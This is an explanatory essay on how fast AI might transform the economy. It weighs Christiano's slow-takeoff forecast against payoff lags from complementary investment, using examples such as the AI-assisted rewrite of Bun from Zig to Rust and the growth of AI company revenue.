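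Partial AI could still earn a lot. In Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Aschenbrenner imagined a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 300 million subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on, which he said would bring in $100 billion a year (the exact figure is $120 billion). But the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is only about 0.1% of it. Even if customers gained five times what they paid, world output would rise by about 0.5%, which is far short of Christiano's test.

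### The challenge, premise by premise

Aschenbrenner's argument and the economics of payoff lags together suggest a challenge to Christiano's forecast. It has four premises:

- AI capability grows continuously.
- Partial AI adds a lot to output only after complementary investment.
- That investment takes longer than the step from partial AI to far more capable AI.
- The far more capable AI needs much less complementary investment.

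If all four are true, AI can affect the economy abruptly even if its capabilities improve gradually. Suppose firms need six years to redesign their work around partial AI, which would then raise output by 20%. After four years, drop-in AI arrives, and firms need only one more year to use it to raise output by 60%. Ignoring other growth, output stays at 100 for four years and then rises to 160 in the fifth. If the redesign had taken two years, output would have reached 120 before drop-in AI arrived, and the later rise to 160 would have been an increase of a third.

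Yudkowsky would reject the claim that capability must grow continuously, since he thinks one design improvement could bring many new abilities. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, although it treats the question as open. It measures a jump by the years of past progress needed to produce the same improvement. If a score had been rising by 10 points a year and one new system raised it by 50, that would be a five-year jump. If AI capability did jump, the economy might still change abruptly, but not because of the payoff lag.

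Continuous progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where neighboring points are close in height but the slope is steep. The objection that payoff lags will keep useful AI from transforming the economy first is stronger if capability grows quickly.

The claim that partial AI needs complementary investment seems to conflict with evidence that some firms gained without much of it. Aldasoro and colleagues, for example, estimated that AI had raised labour productivity in European firms by 4%. But that one-off gain is tiny compared with growth of 19% a year for four years. The challenge depends only on the weaker claim that partial AI can't have effects on that scale until firms redesign their work. The findings on programmers support this weaker claim, since AI increased the code they wrote far more than the software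 they released.

Start-ups have no old procedures to replace, just as a manufacturer without an old mill could go straight to an electric one. If they could use partial AI well from the beginning, they might not have to wait for established firms to change. But to transform the economy, they would have to grow until they produced a large share of world output, which means winning customers, raising money and often getting permission from regulators. That growth could be faster than reorganising existing firms, but it would still take time.

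The third premise depends on whether redesign or research moves faster. Tom Davidson, who models AI progress, estimated the speed of research in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive work arrives by 2100, he gave these probabilities for how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%.

| Time from 20% to 100% | Cognitive tasks in the world economy | AI research and development tasks |
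|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The first column is faster because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it should already be doing more than 20% of AI research, which speeds up the remaining progress.

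Brynjolfsson and Hitt found much larger gains from computers over five to seven years than over one. If firms needed seven years to redesign their work around partial AI, far more capable AI would have at least an even chance of arriving first under Davidson's estimates. Those estimates are one researcher's judgments, though, and the period they cover starts only when AI does 20% of cognitive tasks. Firms can begin reorganising before then, and some may already have finished. Christiano's point about short development cycles also suggests that firms might need less than seven years, because they might get useful products sooner than they did with computers.

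AI research costs money. If partial AI pays off late, its developers may earn too little to build its successor, and research will slow until firms catch up. The pace of research would then depend partly on the pace of adoption. Aschenbrenner's Office example suggests that developers could still earn enough, since revenue of $100 billion a year could pay for a lot of research while making up a tiny share of world output. Investors may also fund research in advance if they expect large profits. But if they lose patience, firms get more time to redesign their work, and the challenge becomes weaker.

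The last premise is that far more capable AI needs much less complementary investment. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have "no immediate impact on the world" and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. If adoption of drop-in AI still depends on managers, customers and regulators, its effects will also spread over years, and there may be no jump. Defenders of the premise can reply that firms already know how to brief a remote employee, share files and check the results, so an AI that fitted into those arrangements would require far less redesign than one that didn't.

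Even if that is right, a remote worker can't do everything. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* cites an estimate by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs account for about 46% of wages. Suppose AI took over all this work for free, and the people who had done it moved to other jobs where they added as much value as before. With wages at about 53% of output, the gain would be:

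0.46 × 0.53 = 0.24

Output would rise by about 24%. That would be extraordinarily abrupt if it happened in a year or two, but it is far short of a doubling. To double output, AI would also have to do much more than the workers it replaced, for example by speeding up invention or running machines that do physical work. So the challenge can show that AI's impact may be abrupt without showing that output will double within a year.

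### What would remain of Christiano's argument

The economist Eli Dourado gives reasons to expect weak economic effects however good AI becomes. According to *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, he thinks land-use rules, permits for energy and transport projects, and expensive clinical trials will hold back growth unless politicians deal with them. For example, if a new medicine takes two years of research and eight years of trials and approval, an AI that did the research instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight. Dourado expects AI to transform media production, but says the size of the media market limits how much that can raise productivity.

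The commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* who quoted Christiano took Dourado's argument to be about what AI does to the economy, not how quickly AI improves. On that reading, the argument should make us expect a slow takeoff without large economic consequences, in which capability grows gradually, rather than little effect until a sudden jump in capability gets AI past the obstacles. This uses "slow takeoff" more loosely than the doubling test does, since a takeoff without economic consequences would never double world output in four years.

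If the challenge succeeds, Christiano can still be right that weaker versions of powerful AI come first and that capability grows continuously. But he would be wrong that each version's economic effect is nearly proportional to its ability, so very powerful AI might arrive before earlier AI has transformed the economy.

A delay in AI's economic payoff would matter for safety. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to give researchers time to try different safety methods and to make it obvious to policymakers that AI was about to change the world. Researchers could still test their methods on weaker systems despite the delay, since that doesn't require economic growth. But policymakers who judged AI by growth figures would get much less warning, although they could look at capability tests or AI companies' revenue instead. Yudkowsky doubted that even obvious changes would produce a sensible response,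 and gave the slow expansion of vaccine production during the Covid pandemic as an example.

Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff could also still prove correct under his doubling test. If drop-in AI raised growth from 3% to 45% a year and held it there for two years before growth sped up further, world output would double within four years, which would satisfy the test. But that growth would have come from drop-in AI, after years in which partial AI had hardly any visible effect on the economy.

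## Whether AI shortens its own payoff lag

AI may be able to do some of the work that delays its own payoff, because it can write software, sort records and draft procedures. An electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. If the payoff lag shrank quickly, steady progress in AI could raise output abruptly.

Marlow Claims saw no gain until three years after its AI tool appeared. That wait could have been shorter in three ways:

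- AI might need less redesign. If the tool had made so few mistakes that supervisors could sign most claims at a glance, Marlow would have closed more claims in year 2 under its old rules. The evidence for this would be that firms buying newer AI gain sooner after the purchase than earlier buyers did, without changing their procedures any more than those buyers.
- AI might do the redesign. It could have sorted Marlow's old records and drafted the new rules in weeks, instead of ten people taking a year. To show this, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without AI, and find that those with AI took fewer months and fewer hours of staff time, including the time spent checking.
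- New firms might displace old ones. A competitor founded in year 1 could have worked under the new rules from its first day and taken Marlow's clients. The evidence would be young firms built around AI winning a growing share of their industry's sales, not just raising a lot of money.

### Making AI easier to use

A small change to a product can remove an obstacle to using it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an example in a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that chose the model automatically.

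Demirer and colleagues found that a stronger model sharply raised the output of people already using Claude Code, which also suggests that better AI can pay off without years of practice. But both examples are about individuals, who can change how they work more easily than a firm can.

OpenAI also sends its own engineers to help customers use its models. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the tractor maker John Deere, where OpenAI's engineers work directly with farmers on recommendations for spraying pesticide. Detroit Edison did much the same for electric motors in 1905. This help can shorten the lag for the customers who get it, but the need for it suggests that AI still has to be adapted a good deal to each business.

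### How AI translated half a million lines of code

Bun is a program that developers use to run and build JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail the use of AI to translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

He wanted to change languages because Bun kept crashing or wasting memory. In Zig, programmers have to write code to release memory the program no longer needs, and they can easily forget to do so or release the same memory twice. Rust handles much of this automatically, and its compiler rejects code with many of these mistakes.

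Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to translate it, with no time to fix bugs or add features, so he would never have asked them to. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 using an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

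The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers down as a guide.
2. Copies of Claude translated three files as a trial and then all 1,448. For each file, two other copies looked for mistakes before a further copy corrected them.
3. Claude fixed errors until the program compiled, then kept fixing it until it passed all of Bun's existing tests on every type of computer it supports.
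4. Sumner watched for problems throughout. When he found one, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once. The first full run went wrong within two minutes because the copies were undoing each other's work, and Sumner had to ban the commands responsible.

Cheaper redesign can also remove a reason to wait. The freight company put off its $10 million redesign because it would have lost $4 million before a better system made the work obsolete. If AI cut the cost to $5 million, the company would come out $1 million ahead, so it would redesign now even knowing that it would have to do so again.

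Some programmers drew a similar conclusion from Bun. Willison (2026) quotes Mitchell Hashimoto's comment that programming languages increasingly no longer lock a project in. If so, old software would hold firms back less than old mills did.

### What the Bun case leaves open

Sumner was describing his own project, which used his employer's product, and the comparison with three engineers is his guess. Nobody also translated Bun by hand to see how long it would take. Outsiders can confirm that the result works well enough to use. In July, Willison inspected the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found good evidence that it contained the Rust version.

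In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that Anthropic shipped about a million lines of code that nobody had reviewed. Andrew Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's developers, so he isn't a neutral critic. But he reasonably asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests to catch new bugs when they had failed to catch the ones that made Sumner want to leave Zig.

The tests were better for checking that the new program behaved like the old one than for checking that the old one was right. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Other copies of Claude had reviewed every line, so "unreviewed" here means unreviewed by people. Whether AI review is good enough depends on how often AI reviewers miss the mistakes AI programmers make.

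Kelley also argues that some of the improvements came from ordinary engineering that the team could have done in Zig. Sumner's figures partly support him. Bun's file for Linux shrank from 88 to 70 megabytes, but the initial rewrite accounted for only 6.8 megabytes of that reduction. But Kelley admits he hadn't thought AI could do the translation.

Writing the code was also only part of the job. Sumner merged the Rust version into Bun's main code on May 14th, but the first stable release, Bun (2026), is dated August 20th, 14 weeks later. In between, the team ran 11 rounds of security review with AI and set up continuous automated testing. They also added many features, so we can't tell how much of the delay the translation caused.

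A bigger limitation is that translating a program differs from redesigning work. Anthropic (2026), in a guide promoting Claude Code, explains that translation suits AI because it divides into thousands of pieces that can proceed in parallel. The old code specifies what the new code should do, tests show whether it does, and each failed test gives the AI its next task.

Marlow had no such help in deciding which claims could go through without a signature. Its old procedures were the problem, so copying them perfectly would have achieved nothing. Marlow might also discover that a new rule was bad only after months of complaints and lawsuits.

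AI can sometimes write a missing test. Mike Krieger, who co-leads an experimental group at Anthropic, used Claude to convert another program into 165,000 lines of code over a weekend. He had no tests that would work on both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven real tasks on each and compared the results. According to Anthropic, individual developers there converted ten software packages within a month. In all these cases, though, an old program supplied the right answer.

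Bun is therefore good evidence that AI can update old software, one kind of complementary investment, much faster than people can. This work is a large part of redesign for some firms, such as banks, but a small part for others.

### How long new firms would take to displace old ones

Start-ups can avoid much of this work because they have little old software and few old habits. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning (2026), who found that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, have fewer layers of management and employ a higher proportion of engineers. This suggests their founders are organising work differently, but it isn't evidence that the firms are more productive or are taking customers from older competitors.

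Even successful start-ups need time to grow. Suppose firms built around AI have 1% of an industry's sales, and total sales stay the same. They will take almost ten years to reach half the market if their sales grow by 50% a year, and between five and six years if their sales double every year. Competition could also push older firms to reorganise sooner, which would shorten the lag even if the start-ups never became very large.

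### What AI companies' revenue shows

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, which may look like evidence that the lag is already shrinking. The table gives annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it is higher than what a fast-growing company earned over the past year.

Willison collected Anthropic's published figures for 2025. Anthropic's 2026 figure comes from *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports figures from the chief financial officer. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) gives a later estimate from unnamed sources.

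| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2025 | $1 billion | company |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | $7 billion | company |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | one unnamed source |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | company |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion | company |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | unnamed sources |

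If the latest figures are right, Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in nine months, and the two companies together now take in roughly $135 billion a year. That is still little more than 0.1% of world output.

Revenue measures what customers are willing to pay, not how much more they produce. Marlow paid for licences in year 2 and closed no more claims than before. A firm may buy AI because it expects gains later, because it wants to experiment, or because its competitors have bought it. If two companies in a lawsuit both pay for AI to write longer arguments, AI companies earn more, but the court may decide no more cases than before.

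Adding up revenue can also count the same money twice. Willison guesses that much of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from businesses that use its models in their own products, particularly start-ups selling coding assistants. If a start-up pays $80 for access to a model and sells its service for $100, the two firms have combined revenue of $180, but the customer has paid only $100.

Revenue can also understate the benefit, since a customer who pays $100 may gain $1,000. A renewed contract is better evidence of a gain than a new one, because the customer has had time to judge the product. To connect revenue with productivity, researchers would need to track whether customers who renew produce more than similar firms that don't use AI.

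AI developers' revenue can also grow rapidly without most firms changing how they work. According to Carollo and colleagues, the companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output, yet most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Much of the growth could come from a small number of heavy users.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a long lag

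Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of AI will take much longer to arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan answers the question of how soon AI will transform society with "over decades". He and Kapoor expect the effects to be gradual even if AI's capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

One account divides the path from a new model to its social effects into four stages: developers build the model, they turn it into useful products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change. Improving the model speeds up the first stage and may help with the second and third, but much of the last depends on groups of people reaching agreement. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay in replacing it is obvious.

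Early internet users had to wait for computers and connections to become affordable, whereas anyone can try a new chatbot the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this barrier has nearly gone, but they think adoption is only slightly faster as a result, because access was never the hardest part of it.

Liability and regulation can slow the adoption of AI in medicine. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Doctors can be sued for malpractice, professional codes limit what they may delegate, and regulators control medical devices. The survey figures are old by AI standards, but a better model doesn't change who is liable for a mistake.

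The two researchers also find that AI often speeds up work that was not causing delays. Earlier technologies have already sped up the easily automated parts of many jobs, and the remaining parts tend to be slow because of regulation or other outside constraints.

We can estimate how much these constraints matter. Suppose a share s of the payoff lag consists of work that AI can do k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. If the steps happen one after another, then:

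**new lag = old lag × (1 − s + s ÷ k)**

The table applies this to a lag of eight years.

| Share of the lag that AI can speed up | New lag if AI is ten times as fast | New lag if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.2 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 4.4 years | 4 years |
| 75% | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |

In the earlier example, the lag shrank from eight years to two. This would be possible only if at least three-quarters of the lag were work that AI could speed up. A software company might meet that condition, but a hospital that had to wait for trials, a new building and a change in the law probably would not.

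Even AI companies lack some physical complements. Carollo and colleagues report that demand for data centres has sharply raised the price of inputs such as memory chips, and may temporarily exceed what manufacturers can produce. Manufacturers can use AI to help design new chip factories, but they still have to build them.

Trust takes time for a different reason. An insurer may want to see a year of correctly settled claims before it lets Marlow stop checking them, and faster software doesn't shorten that year. The insurer might accept thousands of simulated claims instead, but only if it believed the simulation was realistic.

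The case for a shorter lag is strongest against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from history. Earlier general-purpose technologies could do little of their own complementary investment, so past delays may be a poor guide to how long AI will take to convert software, clean up data or write training material. Their argument about laws and institutions is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on what AI can do inside a firm.

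They also apply it to AI that improves itself, arguing that an AI can't overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does become able to improve itself.

### AI laboratories as their own customers

If AI shortens the lag anywhere, it should do so first in the laboratories that develop it. Their work is mostly digital, and software tests can check much of it quickly. Their managers already believe in AI, and staff who find a fault in a model can tell colleagues who can fix it. They can also start using new tools early. Sumner used Claude Fable 5 before its public release, and Claude Code included the Rust version of Bun about nine weeks before its first stable release.

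AI developers report rapid change in how they write code. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. These figures don't show which company uses AI more, because they come from different dates and the companies may count code differently.

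They also don't show how much faster either company works. Demirer and colleagues found that a large rise in code led to a much smaller rise in released software, and the same can happen in a laboratory.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so they were partly rating themselves.

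Yet Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time needed for a project, and Claude now does it instantly. The other 74% takes as long as before, so the laboratory works faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35

A 35% gain would be large but well short of doubling the laboratory's pace, which would require AI to eliminate half the time its work takes. Claude may also help with work that people lead, which would raise the figure, but the supervision it needs would lower it.

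Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Carollo and colleagues describe AI research as many small experimental training runs, followed by a final run that can use tens of thousands of connected chips. If AI writes the code for ten experiments in the time it used to take to write one, nine may have to wait for chips, so the payoff can depend on hardware even inside a laboratory.

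### Fast research and slow firms

These limits might ease in research long before they do elsewhere. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up some research, and cite an apparent solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous unsolved question in mathematics. Mathematicians can check and use a proof without reorganising a company, but a possible new medicine still has to go through trials.

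Suppose AI laboratories began making three years' worth of progress every year, measured at the old pace, while other firms still took six years to put each new system to use. For the first six years, those firms would benefit only from systems built before the acceleration, so their productivity would grow no faster than before. By then, the technology they used would be 18 years of ordinary progress behind the best available, up from six.

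Research would have changed abruptly, but laboratories are such a small part of the economy that the change would hardly appear in national output. What happened next would depend on why other firms were slow. If old software and unfinished procedures had held them up, much better AI might fix both and let them catch up quickly. If they were waiting for regulators, courts or builders, the gap could keep growing for years.
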